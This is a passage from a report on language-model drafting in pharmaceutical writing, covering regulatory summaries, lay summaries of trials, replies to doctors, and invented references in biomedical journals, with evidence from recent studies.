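The 97% covers only the time to a first draft. The researchers describe a longer process, in which experts refine the draft, trace it to its sources and check it for completeness before submission. They did not time those steps, but they estimated that 60% to 70% of cases needed reorganization and 70% to 80% needed cuts.

Checking a longer draft could alone use up much of the time AutoIND saved. Suppose an expert's summary runs to 50 pages and a careful check takes 20 minutes a page, or about 17 hours. A draft four times as long would take about 67 hours. The extra 50 hours are more than half of what AutoIND saved, and they don't include the time needed to add missing content. An editor could cut the repetition first, but would have to read enough of the draft to know what is safe to cut.

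Regulators have seen the same thing happen without AI. In a pilot, EMA asked drug companies to fill in the factual sections of its assessment reports. The assessors still had to verify the text, add missing information and remove promotional language, which cancelled the expected saving. Most of the companies had reused text from the overviews in their applications, which are meant to interpret the data as well as report them.

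The researchers expect AutoIND to still save time after several rounds of revision. They may well be right, because the initial saving of 96 hours leaves a lot of time for corrections. But we can't tell from the study whether the final saving would be 70 hours or 10.

Later accounts of the study have been less careful. Weave Bio (2026) announced in September that Takeda would use the platform in 14 active drug programmes, and said the study had found "approximately 95%" faithfulness to source data, a figure that does not appear in the paper's text. A trade report, *Weave Bio and Takeda Deploy AI Regulatory Automation Across 14 Global Programs* (Pennic, 2026), added that faster drafting had shortened overall preparation time by 60%, but the study did not measure overall preparation time.

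The announcement does include some new results from extending the software to answer regulators' questions about applications. Across more than 100 questions, the companies found no errors in the data it extracted, but its answers averaged 68% for quality, against a target of 50% to 70%. With a target that low, the companies evidently expect people to do a lot of rewriting.

Other evaluations have also relied on estimates of human time. *AI-Assisted RWE Study Design and Reporting*, a 2026 conference poster on studies that use data from routine care, uses participants' estimates of how long they would need to write documents equivalent to the AI drafts. *A Generative AI Suite for Real-World Evidence Study Documentation*, another 2026 poster, reports 58.7 hours saved per use, based on 15 survey responses.

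Measuring the finished document is feasible. Kyoto University's completed trial, *LLM-Assisted vs Manual Writing for Clinical Documentation*, compared how long clinicians took to finish hospital discharge summaries with and without a language model, using simulated patient records. Takeda has 14 programmes on the platform and could run a similar comparison on its next few applications.

### What newer models still get wrong

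GPT-4 Turbo is three years older than the best models of late 2026, and some of AutoIND's faults, such as inconsistent names for a compound, look fixable with a newer model or a stricter prompt. The closest evidence, which comes from other documents, suggests that omissions and unsupported statements are harder to eliminate.

Lin, Low and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, tested how well nine models could turn clinical trial protocols into structured data. They used 150 protocols with a median length of 122 pages. Five of the seven authors work for Medidata, which makes clinical trial software. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5, worked as agents that could search the file, run code and revise their approach. The study tested extraction rather than drafting, but a draft will be incomplete if the extraction misses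 information that belongs in it.

The agents were good at copying, and the best reached an F1 score of 87.8% on eligibility criteria. F1 falls when an agent misses items or adds wrong ones. On endpoints the best score was 67.4%, and it dropped to 58.7% when the agent also had to match each endpoint to the right objective. The errors seldom came from failing to find the right pages. With one exception, the seven strongest models opened at least 84.8% of the necessary pages on every task. In the timeline task, all nine models opened nearly every page they needed but recovered at most 23.2% of the planned patient visits and other encounters. That task had only three protocols, so the exact percentage means little, but the pattern matches the larger tests.

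This suggests that better search may not prevent omissions like AutoIND's, because the model may well have the right page when it leaves something out. A writer who checks only that the software retrieved the correct report will miss these omissions.

AI drafts also still contain unsupported statements. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, compared consent texts by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-pro with texts physicians had written for the same 70 rheumatology patients, who were in routine care rather than a trial. The design was stronger than Takeda and Weave's, since three rheumatologists scored both versions without knowing the source, and two other physicians checked each clinical statement against the patient's record. The model's texts had a median score of 60 against the physicians' 50, and covered risks, benefits and alternatives better.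 But they were harder to read, and 27.1% of them contained hallucinations, typically a claim about the patient that the record did not support, while the physicians' texts contained none.

*Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model, Mistral 8x22B, on consent forms for clinical trials. According to a later review, *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, the model's forms scored 76.39% for readability, against 66.67% for forms that people wrote. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two kinds of form were equally accurate.

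In early tests by Markey and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, GPT-4 wrote sections of trial protocols. It scored above 80% for relevance and medical terminology, but 40% or less for clinical logic and for references. When the researchers used retrieval to add regulatory guidance and data from a trial registry, both weak scores rose to about 80%.

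A more recent study, *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), reported a much smaller gain. Williams evaluated 1,800 trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the main failure in all three. Retrieval from a database of linked medical publications raised the faithfulness score by 0.013, a statistically significant gain that a reader would hardly notice.

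### When the text matches its source and is still wrong

Newer models also draft the statistical documents on which summaries depend. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Keane (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan, run and describe an analysis of real treatment data from 7,802 eyes, using a published study as the reference for comparison. The model drafted nine analysis plans, all with the right statistical methods. Of its 17 narrative summaries, eight were fully satisfactory and two contained clinically meaningful errors.

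One of the two mistakes would have passed an ordinary quality control check, because the text matched the program's output. The model's program had split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, and one result came out reversed. The text then reported that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and called this paradoxical. Finding the mistake took someone who could read the code, though an eye doctor might have questioned the result.

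Running the model again doesn't reliably expose such errors. In six of Keane's runs, the model set a cut-off incorrectly and so dropped the same 184 cases from the analysis. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, a 2026 case study, used ChatGPT to help derive a safe daily exposure to a chemical, and the outputs varied between runs. Someone should look into any disagreement between runs, but runs that agree may share a mistake.

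### How a total score can hide a dangerous error

The consent texts in Xie and colleagues' study earned a higher total score than the physicians' even though more than a quarter of them contained hallucinations. Any rubric that adds accuracy scores to style scores can produce the same result, including the one in the AutoIND study. *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI* (Viswanathan, 2026) unintentionally illustrates this problem with its proposed standard quality index for regulatory writing. Viswanathan is head of engineering at Peer AI, which has published a white paper on the same framework.

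In the example, an AI draft states that a product remained stable for 24 months, but the study had run for only 23. Viswanathan gives the sentence 50 out of 100 for accuracy and between 90 and 96 for compliance, clarity, consistency, completeness and efficiency. Accuracy counts for a quarter of the total score, which is 82.25. Even with an accuracy score of zero, the total would be 69.75, slightly more than AutoIND's first application received. An invented shelf life can lead a patient to take an expired drug, and good formatting does not reduce that risk. Companies would do better to report accuracy separately and reject any draft with a critical error, whatever its total.

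Viswanathan also proposes post-edit distance, the share of the text that people change before they approve it. Correcting 24 to 23 changes one character in 117, or 0.85%. A low figure may mean either that the draft was good or that a tired reviewer let the error through.

Similarity measures have a related weakness, because an entry with the wrong dose could score about as well as a correct one. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* (Baluguri and Anderson, 2026) found that AI-drafted entries for a public trial registry were close in meaning to human-written ones, with a median similarity of about 0.82. The paper's count of required fields is more useful to a checker. It found that 91% were present in the study-design section and 75% in the section on treatments, while the narrative sections varied more.

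A program can do that sort of counting. The Takeda and Weave researchers recommend using mandatory fields, word limits and rule-based checks alongside the language model. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes such a system for trial results, in which language models help find and extract statements and ordinary programs check the arithmetic and logic. The system was tested on simulated trial documents with labelled errors. Lin and colleagues gave a smaller model task-specific instructions and a step for checking its own work. Its scores rose by 6.2 to 59.4 points, enough to match or beat some of the leading models.

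A rule requiring a dose-formulation statement for every GLP study would have caught AutoIND's most consistent omission on the first run. A rule for what to emphasize is much harder to write, because whether one rat's liver damage belongs in the opening paragraph depends on the dose, the drug and the findings in the other 60 reports.

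## Writing for patients and doctors: lay summaries and medical information replies

If an AI draft of a lay summary or medical information reply leaves something out, people outside the drug company are unlikely to notice. Patients who read about a trial on a public website usually have neither the study report nor the training to use it. Doctors are better placed to check, but a busy doctor who asks the company about a side effect relies on it to have read the trials. By contrast, an FDA toxicologist who finds a drug summary lacking in detail can open the study report behind it.

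### A summary within a year

European law requires a lay summary for clinical trials of medicines. A chapter of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Start, End, Temporary Halt, and Early Termination of a Clinical Trial*, requires the sponsor to submit the summary to a public database within one year of the trial's end, whatever the outcome. A sponsor can take longer only for scientific reasons set out in the protocol. For trials in children, the limit is six months, according to *Good Lay Summary Practice*, an article on the European guidance of the same name. From 31 January 2025, the duty covers every trial, including those already under way, according to Schuetz (2022). An annex to the regulation, the EU's *Content of the Summary of the Results of the Clinical Trial* (2014), lists what the summary must include, such as the reasons for the trial and the number of participants in each region.

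The law does not provide for anyone to check a lay summary's content before publication, as Citeline's *Care Needed With Plain Language Summaries Of EU Study Results* pointed out before the law took effect. In the invented blood-pressure trial, an FDA reviewer eventually found the two patients the report had left out, but a lay summary may reach patients without anyone outside the company having checked it.

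According to ECRIN's *Summaries of clinical trial results for laypersons* (2017), the European guidance on lay summaries covers planning, writing, translation and publication, and calls for a balanced account of benefits and risks. The guidance does not cover how to divide the work between software and people.

### Dividing the work

*Considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in the creation of lay summaries* (Edwards, 2025) proposes a way to divide the work between AI and people. The proposal is on behalf of a working group from more than 15 organisations, including drug companies and a patient-focused nonprofit. Under this proposal, a model drafts the summary from the protocol, the study report and tables of group results, using no data that could identify a patient. Medical writers and health literacy specialists correct the draft. After a quality control and compliance check,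 the sponsor's usual reviewers and patient advocates approve the text.

The group had in mind a failure from 2023, when large numbers of AI-written lay summaries appeared online without proper human review. The summaries disappeared after people raised serious concerns about their accuracy.

The group's checklist starts with comparing every fact and statistic with the source documents. Reviewers should also look for oversimplified or illogical statements, measure the reading level, and consider whether the text suits readers from different cultures. Reviewers should check the tone separately, because models are trained on marketing copy as well as scientific writing and may make a result sound better than it was. Patients and members of the public should say whether they can follow the text.

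The group's advice on tone is contradictory. Edwards asks for neutral language, but the sample prompts tell the model to be "compassionate and encouraging". If a drug failed to slow a disease, an encouraging account of the trial is likely to mislead patients. One prompt also asks for a section headed "What does this mean for me?", but no one can answer that for an individual patient from a trial's average result. If a company copies these prompts, its reviewers will have more text to remove.

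Edwards also offers sample wording for disclosing AI use, partly because the EU AI Act requires a label on some published AI text. One sample states that the study team and patient representatives have verified all the content, so a company can truthfully use it only if they have done so.

### What readers understood

Most studies of AI-written summaries start from journal abstracts or from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence of many trials. The model's task is easier in these studies than it would be at a sponsor, where it has to pick out the main findings from tables and a long report. In an abstract, an expert has already done this.

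The strongest of these studies is a randomized trial by Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*. They assigned 465 adults to read either three summaries drafted with ChatGPT and checked by people, or the three published human summaries of the same reviews. Average scores on a ten-item questionnaire were 88.9% for the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% for the human ones. Readers trusted both kinds about equally and mostly couldn't tell them apart. But people had corrected numerical errors in the AI drafts before the trial began, so the results apply only to corrected drafts. The researchers did not establish whether drafting with ChatGPT and correcting the drafts took less time than writing the summaries from scratch.

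Uncorrected AI text did worse in an earlier experiment by Guo, Sohn and colleagues, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (2025). They took 50 human summaries, had a model write six versions of each, and gave them to 150 people without medical training. The readers rated the AI and human texts about the same but answered more questions correctly after reading the human ones, even though standard readability formulas had scored the AI texts as easier. Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the versions the model had been told to keep simple.

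The main comparison included all 1,346 complete responses, but only 459 of them passed the researchers' stricter checks on attention and speed. The finding probably still holds, because careless answers are more likely to make a real difference look smaller than to create a false one.

A newer model did better in a study by Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), *RELAY*. Fifty people read three expert summaries and then three personalized ones, which GPT-5.2 wrote after each reader had asked it at least three questions about the research. The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83, although 13 people scored lower. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may account for some of the gain, and asking questions may itself have helped. Readers' ratings of a summary were unrelated to how well they understood it.

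Other studies asked for opinions of the text and did not test understanding. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared 18 AI summaries with the published human ones. Assessors thought the AI text fit to submit in 64% of assessments and the human text in 36%. In a separate check against Cochrane's guidance, two of the paper's co-authors found that the AI text described the limitations of the evidence well enough in 64% of assessments and the human text in 36%. However, the researchers had built ChatGPT's prompt from the same guidance, which the people who wrote the human summaries may not have followed. Both sets of summaries required a college reading level.

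The human texts in these comparisons also contain errors. In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, two raters scored 204 published lay summaries for factual accuracy. One gave full marks to 71% of them and the other to 62%. For the versions ChatGPT-4 wrote from a simple prompt, the figures were 82% and 79%. In the twelve-team competition described in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), the best systems rivalled people on accuracy and completeness but not on simplicity or brevity.

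AI drafts can also save writers time. In *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing* (McMinn, Grant and colleagues, 2025), ten medical writers produced one-page summaries. Writing from scratch took 165 minutes on average, while revising a draft from a specialized AI tool took 98. Expert reviewers rated the revised drafts slightly more accurate (3.9 out of 5, versus 3.5). Some of the researchers work for Sorcero, an AI company, and others for the drug company UCB. Their own results give only modest support for using a specialized tool, since drafts from ordinary ChatGPT with a one-sentence prompt took 115 minutes to revise and scored 4.0.

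A case study at the data services company Staburo is closer to a sponsor's work because it used trial results. According to Citeline's *AI-Generated Plain Language Summaries Of Trial Results Can Save Time*, AI drafts that a writer had reviewed were as good as a medical writer's summaries, but the raw output could be unreliable.

### How plainer words change the meaning

A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose 1,000 people take a new drug to prevent stroke for a year, and another 1,000 take a placebo. Ten people on the drug have a stroke, and 20 on placebo. The lay summary reports:

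> The medicine cut the risk of stroke in half.

The sentence is correct about the relative risk, which is 1% divided by 2%, or one half. It leaves out the absolute risk, which fell by one percentage point, so about 100 people would have to take the drug for a year to prevent one stroke. Of the 1,000 people on placebo, 980 had no stroke. A reader who doesn't know how rare strokes were may expect a much larger benefit.

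The effect is worse if the summary describes harm in the other way. Suppose 20 people on the drug had serious bleeding, and ten on placebo. "Serious bleeding rose by one percentage point" sounds minor beside a halved risk of stroke, but each figure describes a difference of ten people. A fairer version gives the counts for both:

> Of 1,000 people who took the medicine for a year, 10 had a stroke and 20 had serious bleeding. Of 1,000 people who took the placebo, 20 had a stroke and 10 had serious bleeding.

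The original sentence would pass a quality control check, because 10 is half of 20. It would even get a better readability score, since those scores depend mostly on how short the sentences and words are.

Words that express doubt are also easy to lose. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* describes how Cochrane matches its wording to the strength of the evidence. Cochrane summaries use "causes a large reduction" when a treatment's effect is large and the evidence strong, and "it is unclear" whether the treatment has an effect when the evidence is very weak. If a model cuts "it is unclear" to shorten a sentence, the summary presents an uncertain effect as a finding.

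McMinn and colleagues also saw models add meaning. One wrote that patients in the second group survived "only" 3 months, which implied a significance the result might not have. Another called a placebo "fake medicine". Models tended to put results in the background section, and one kept describing an obesity survey as a long COVID survey, whatever settings the researchers tried. The specialized tool used GPT-3.5, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

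Lay readers need explanations that the source doesn't contain, so some additions are necessary, but they are harder to check. *RELAY* scored claims taken from the abstract separately from added explanations, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. When GPT-5.2 also wrote the summaries, without personalizing them, the abstract supported 97.6% of the claims taken from it. The judge could confirm only 64.2% of the added explanations against five short extracts from the medical literature, and about 51% when the model tailored the text to a reader's profile. An explanation can be true without appearing in those extracts, so the unconfirmed ones are not necessarily false. But the figures do show how much of a lay summary an ordinary comparison with the source may miss. An older comparison, *FactPICO* (2024), found a similar trade-off, in which models that wrote more simply also added more unsupported statements.

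### Bias and translation

McMinn and colleagues used a model to summarize an article on breast cancer, and it kept calling the patients women no matter how they changed the prompt or settings. Men can get breast cancer too, and a man with the disease could reasonably conclude that the results did not apply to him. Some models returned nothing when asked to simplify the title of a trial of hydroxychloroquine, a drug that had attracted conspiracy theories during the pandemic, but produced an answer when the researchers replaced the drug's name with "paxlovid".

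Personalizing a summary can introduce another kind of bias. In *RELAY*, the small model Qwen3-4B added or strengthened a biased description of a protected group in 6.5% of summaries when its prompt included a first-person life story of the reader. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did so in none of their summaries. A plain list of the reader's characteristics caused fewer problems than a life story.

The comprehension studies leave out many of the people lay summaries are meant to help. All 50 of Chan and colleagues' readers answered a question about risk correctly, and Devane and colleagues accepted only people who rated their English reading at least 7 out of 10. Patients who struggle with numbers or with English may find an AI summary harder to understand than these readers did, and a company can find out only by testing its summaries with them.

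Trials in several European countries also need summaries in several languages. None of these experiments tested AI translation, and the Danish assessors in Ágústsdóttir and colleagues' study read the summaries in English. For official product information, EMA expects close human supervision when companies use AI to draft or translate. Lay summaries need similar care, because a translation can change how certain a claim sounds. The English "may reduce the risk" expresses doubt, while the German "kann das Risiko senken" can also mean that the drug is able to reduce it. A translator should work from the approved text, and a native speaker should compare the numbers and the expressions of doubt in both versions.

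### Answering doctors' questions

When doctors ask a company about one of its drugs, the medical information department often replies with a standard document that summarizes the published evidence. *Creation of Scientific Response Documents for Addressing Product Medical Information Inquiries* (Lau, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of an industry consortium, answered by 16 of its 33 members. On average, a department wrote 614 new documents a year at 8.3 hours each and updated 1,352 at 3.8 hours each, more than 10,000 hours in total. Respondents ranked paraphrasing articles as the most time-consuming step, followed by checking the paraphrase against the article.

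The researchers then built a process that uses older machine learning to select sentences and language models to rewrite them.

| Step | What does the work | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Select sentences from an article | Classifiers that sort sentences into categories such as safety and efficacy | AUC from 0.67 for endpoints to 0.85 for treatment |
| Shorten the selection | BART, a language model trained to summarize | No separate score |
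| Reword it, in several versions | GPT-3 | Closeness to the original in meaning and in wording |
| Choose a version | Human reviewers | Their rankings, which differed |

AUC measures how well a classifier separates one category from the rest, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.67, a classifier given one sentence about endpoints and one about something else would rank the endpoint sentence higher about two times out of three. The advantage of these simple classifiers is that staff can see why a classifier chose a sentence and can retrain it in seconds.

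People choose the final version, and they are also involved in earlier steps. Three specialists labelled the sentences used to train the classifiers, and a fourth reviewed the labels. Staff edited the output of each step by hand before it went into the next. The researchers did not measure the factual accuracy of the finished text or the time saved. They trained the classifiers only on prose, leaving out tables, where articles report many of their numbers.

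The paper's examples show why accuracy needed measuring. One passage compares two diabetes drugs, sitagliptin and glimepiride. It reports that side effects were more common on glimepiride, mainly because of low blood sugar, and that a woman on sitagliptin left the study after a serious fall in her blood platelets, which the investigator attributed to the drug. BART's summary left out both facts but kept the phrase "the only other adverse event", so a doctor could not tell what the first one was. GPT-3 then reworded BART's summary and could not restore the missing facts.

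The rewritten text in the second example, which compares sitagliptin with glipizide, also omitted low blood sugar, yet it scored 0.86 for similarity in meaning. The original passage had again given low blood sugar as the main reason for the difference in side effects. A doctor choosing between the drugs for an elderly patient would need to know this, because an episode of low blood sugar could make the patient fall and break a hip.

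BART and GPT-3 are long out of date, and current models would probably keep more of the passage. But the agents Lin and colleagues tested in 2026 still missed items on pages they had opened, so a reviewer should read the article first and then check that the reply includes the article's main safety findings.

### How much review these documents need

A company can reasonably argue that a lay summary needs less review than a study report. Statisticians and physicians have already approved the report, and the summary is only a few pages long, so a reviewer can quickly check its numbers against the report. Companies also have to meet a deadline, and a late summary doesn't help patients.

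A reviewer can use the approved report to check whether ten people had a stroke, but not whether "cut in half" will mislead a patient, and the report may not contain the explanations that the model added. No regulator has to approve the summary before patients read it, and patients might use it to decide whether to ask for a drug or stop taking one. The review should therefore be at least as strict about each sentence as the review of a study report, although it can take fewer hours. Reviewers should spend more of that time checking meaning than looking for copying errors.

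Replies to doctors are somewhat better protected against errors, because they cite published articles that a doctor can look up. But a company sends the same standard reply to many doctors, so one omission can affect the treatment of many patients. A second specialist should compare each standard reply with the cited articles before its first use and after each update.

Patients should be among the reviewers of lay summaries, and the company should test what they understood as well as ask whether they liked the text. In the stroke example, it could ask them how many of 1,000 people avoided a stroke by taking the drug. If several readers answer 500, the writer needs to change the sentence, even though every number in it is right.

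## Journal articles: authorship, disclosure and invented references

A drug company's reply to a doctor can only be as reliable as the journal articles it cites, and drug companies fund many of those articles. An article about a trial takes its results from the same tables as the clinical study report, but its introduction and discussion rely on other people's research. A language model drafting those sections can cite an article that doesn't exist, a mistake that matters less in a study report. The named authors are responsible for the references, as they are for the rest of the article.

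### How a company-funded article gets written

A trial article's authors are usually doctors who ran the trial, together with physicians and statisticians from the company. A professional medical writer often drafts the text. The writer asks the authors what they think the results mean, prepares an outline, and works from the study report and its tables. The authors comment on each draft until they all approve one for submission.

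Many medical journals follow the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which require an author to have contributed substantially to the study, helped to write or revise the article, approved the final version and agreed to answer for the work. A writer who only turns other people's results into prose doesn't qualify, so the authors thank the writer in the acknowledgements and state who paid for the writing.

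Companies used to publish ghostwritten articles more often. The person who did much of the writing goes unnamed in these articles, and readers credit the listed authors, who may have done little. Some of the best-known evidence comes from lawsuits over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Joseph Ross and colleagues studied documents from the litigation and reported in JAMA in 2008 that Merck employees had drafted articles about clinical trials before the company recruited academics, who often became first authors. One draft listed the first author as "External author?". Merck disputed the account.

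In 2017 the American Medical Writers Association (AMWA), the European Medical Writers Association (EMWA) and the International Society for Medical Publication Professionals (ISMPP) issued a joint statement on the legitimate role of professional medical writers. They hold that a professional writer may draft an article if the authors shape its content from an early stage and use the acknowledgements to disclose the writer's name, the help given and the funding source.

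Authors also need the data. In a new passage, ICMJE (2026) asks that agreements for sponsored research expressly give authors access to the data behind the results. When academics and company staff write together, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data. This access matters more when a model drafts the text, because an author who receives only the manuscript of the blood-pressure trial cannot tell that it omits the two patients with liver findings.

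### What journals and writers' associations ask

The current version of ICMJE's recommendations, from January 2026, added a section on AI. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors who use AI should describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the article, and should carefully review and edit the output. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks users to name the tool and its purpose.

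Disclosure rules are less clear for small uses of AI. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes correcting spelling and grammar with AI as generally acceptable, but an acceptable use might still need disclosing. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *AI Best Practices* explicitly exempts spelling and grammar checkers. For any other tool, authors must state its name, version and developer, when they used it and what it did, and must accept full responsibility for the content. These requirements cover earlier drafts as well as the final one.

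The rule on earlier drafts is hard to follow when a professional writer is involved. The writer isn't an author, and the doctor who fills in the journal's form may answer "no" because he or she doesn't know that an agency used a model for the first draft. Sponsors could prevent this by requiring the writer to send the authors a list of the tools used with every draft.

The writers' associations ask for less detail. In its November 2023 position statement, ISMPP (2023) recognised AI's potential value, called for human oversight and responsible use, and urged members to learn more about the technology, according to The Publication Plan's *AI in medical publishing* (2023). ISMPP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists more practical guidance from September 2025. The society's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions and Answers* advises small groups to start slowly, with separate sections of a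 manuscript or abstract. ISMPP was still gathering information about company practice in February 2026, when its *AI Policies in Medical Publications* (2026) invited members to answer a survey on where they needed further guidance.

| Guidance | What it asks | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE recommendations, 2026 | No AI authors; disclosure; human review and responsibility | Authors who submit to journals that require it |
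| Joint statement, 2017 | Early involvement of authors; disclosure of the writer and the funding | Nobody by law; a sponsor can put it in a contract |
| ISMPP statement and guidance, 2023 and 2025 | Human oversight, responsible use, AI literacy | Advice to members |
| AMWA code of ethics | Objectivity, scientific accuracy and fair balance | A professional standard for members |
| EMWA working group on AI | Discussion and advice | Nobody |

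Of these, only the journals' rules carry a serious penalty, because a journal can reject or retract an article. But authors have to check which rules apply, because in May 2025 ICMJE stopped listing the journals that claim to follow its recommendations.

### Counting references to articles that don't exist

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that such tools invent references, so he checked them through several rounds of revision. A journal editor still questioned one, which turned out to be an article the tool had made up. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz told 林 (2026) that if someone who works on AI could miss the error, an ordinary researcher could too.

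Topaz and colleagues then audited about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Their software compared each citation with the record listed under its identifier. If the two differed and further filters found no innocent explanation, the software searched four databases and counted the reference as invented only if none of them contained it. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, among the 97.1 million references that the software could check. The software's precision was 91%, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be false alarms.

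According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between New Year and mid-February 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because the people who write treatment guidelines rely on reviews.

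*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used another method and found a much higher rate. The researchers searched for the title of every reference in a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers and counted those with no match. Some references had no match even before language models were widely used, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers treated only the increase over that earlier level as invented. By August 2025 that increase was 0.27% of references, or one in 370. Topaz's figures for the end of 2025 work out at about one in 7,600.

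Part of this twentyfold gap probably arises because Topaz's team could verify only references with a usable identifier, which an invented one may well lack. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could instead be too high, because it would rise if authors began to cite more real sources that the databases don't cover. The true rate for medicine may lie between the two.

Neither count proves that a language model invented any particular reference. Topaz's team notes that paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals the archive includes may have contributed to the rise. But the timing is consistent with language models contributing too. Zhao and colleagues also found that on arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use had more unmatched references.

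In Topaz's audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, which suggests that their authors accepted a model's suggestions without looking each one up, rather than faking whole papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate falls sharply as the number of authors grows. This may favour company-funded trials, which tend to have long author lists, although the researchers report no separate rate for them. Peer review removes few invented references. When the researchers followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

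### What newer models change

AI models may already be inventing fewer references. A 2023 test of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, found that 55% of its references were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some still did. Papers published in early 2026 used the tools of 2025, so the rate of invented references in published papers could soon fall. Those already in print will remain unless journals remove them.

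A fake reference from an older model can also pass a quick check. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote reviews on three psychiatric disorders, and 35 of its 176 references were invented. It supplied a DOI, the permanent code that links to an article, for 33 of the 35. In 21 cases the code led to a real but unrelated article, so someone who only checked that the link opened would accept all 21. The share of invented references was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which suggests that references on less-studied diseases need particular care.

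A cited article can be real and still not support the claim. For example, a draft might state that 2% of patients on similar drugs develop raised liver enzymes when the cited article reports 0.2%. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem than invented ones. People made such mistakes long before AI, and about one reference in four in medical journals contains some error, according to reviews that Topaz's team cites. Software can confirm that an article exists, but somebody should also open it and find the sentence that supports the claim.

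### Retractions, and the case for correcting instead

In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identification numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Many authors would have considered this a clerical job that hardly needed checking. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), most of the dozen or so references appear in no public database. The authors had also broken the journal's rules by using an AI-generated figure.

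In May, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article whose only author, a high school student, had used AI to find and interpret sources. The journal also reported signs of manipulated peer review. An earlier case, involving a paper on fertility in Hong Kong, led to the paper's retraction and the senior author's resignation as an associate dean. The university also said the first author, a doctoral student, would face its disciplinary process.

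Such consequences are unusual. At the time of Topaz's audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Editors disagree about how publishers should respond. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for the whole paper and retraction might make others more careful. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two incidental references are false, and retraction when the paper's conclusions depend on false references. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented.

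Whether an invented reference is misconduct also depends on how it was used. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* distinguishes ordinary references from those that function as data. In a review that pools the results of published trials, citing an invented trial adds made-up data. But misconduct also involves intent, PLOS's head of publication ethics told Retraction Watch, and the author's institution, not the journal, is responsible for judging it.

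Topaz's position seems fairer to readers, since retracting a sound trial over one invented reference in its introduction would remove good evidence. But a correction should come only after a check of the whole reference list and the text that depends on it, because an author who failed to look up one reference may have failed to look up others. Publishers could avoid much of this by checking references before peer review, as Topaz's team recommends. The *Science* journals already use automated checks and, according to a spokesperson, had not found an invented reference in any paper they published.

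### Does disclosure inform readers?

Few authors disclose any use of AI. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) reports on two JAMA studies of disclosure. Roy Perlis and colleagues found that authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts sent to 13 JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025. Sara Schroter and colleagues found a rate of 5.7% among more than 25,000 submissions to BMJ journals in 2024. Both figures probably understate actual use. In a separate study of 3,374 orthopaedic papers, an AI detector flagged 16.7%, although such detectors also flag text that people wrote.

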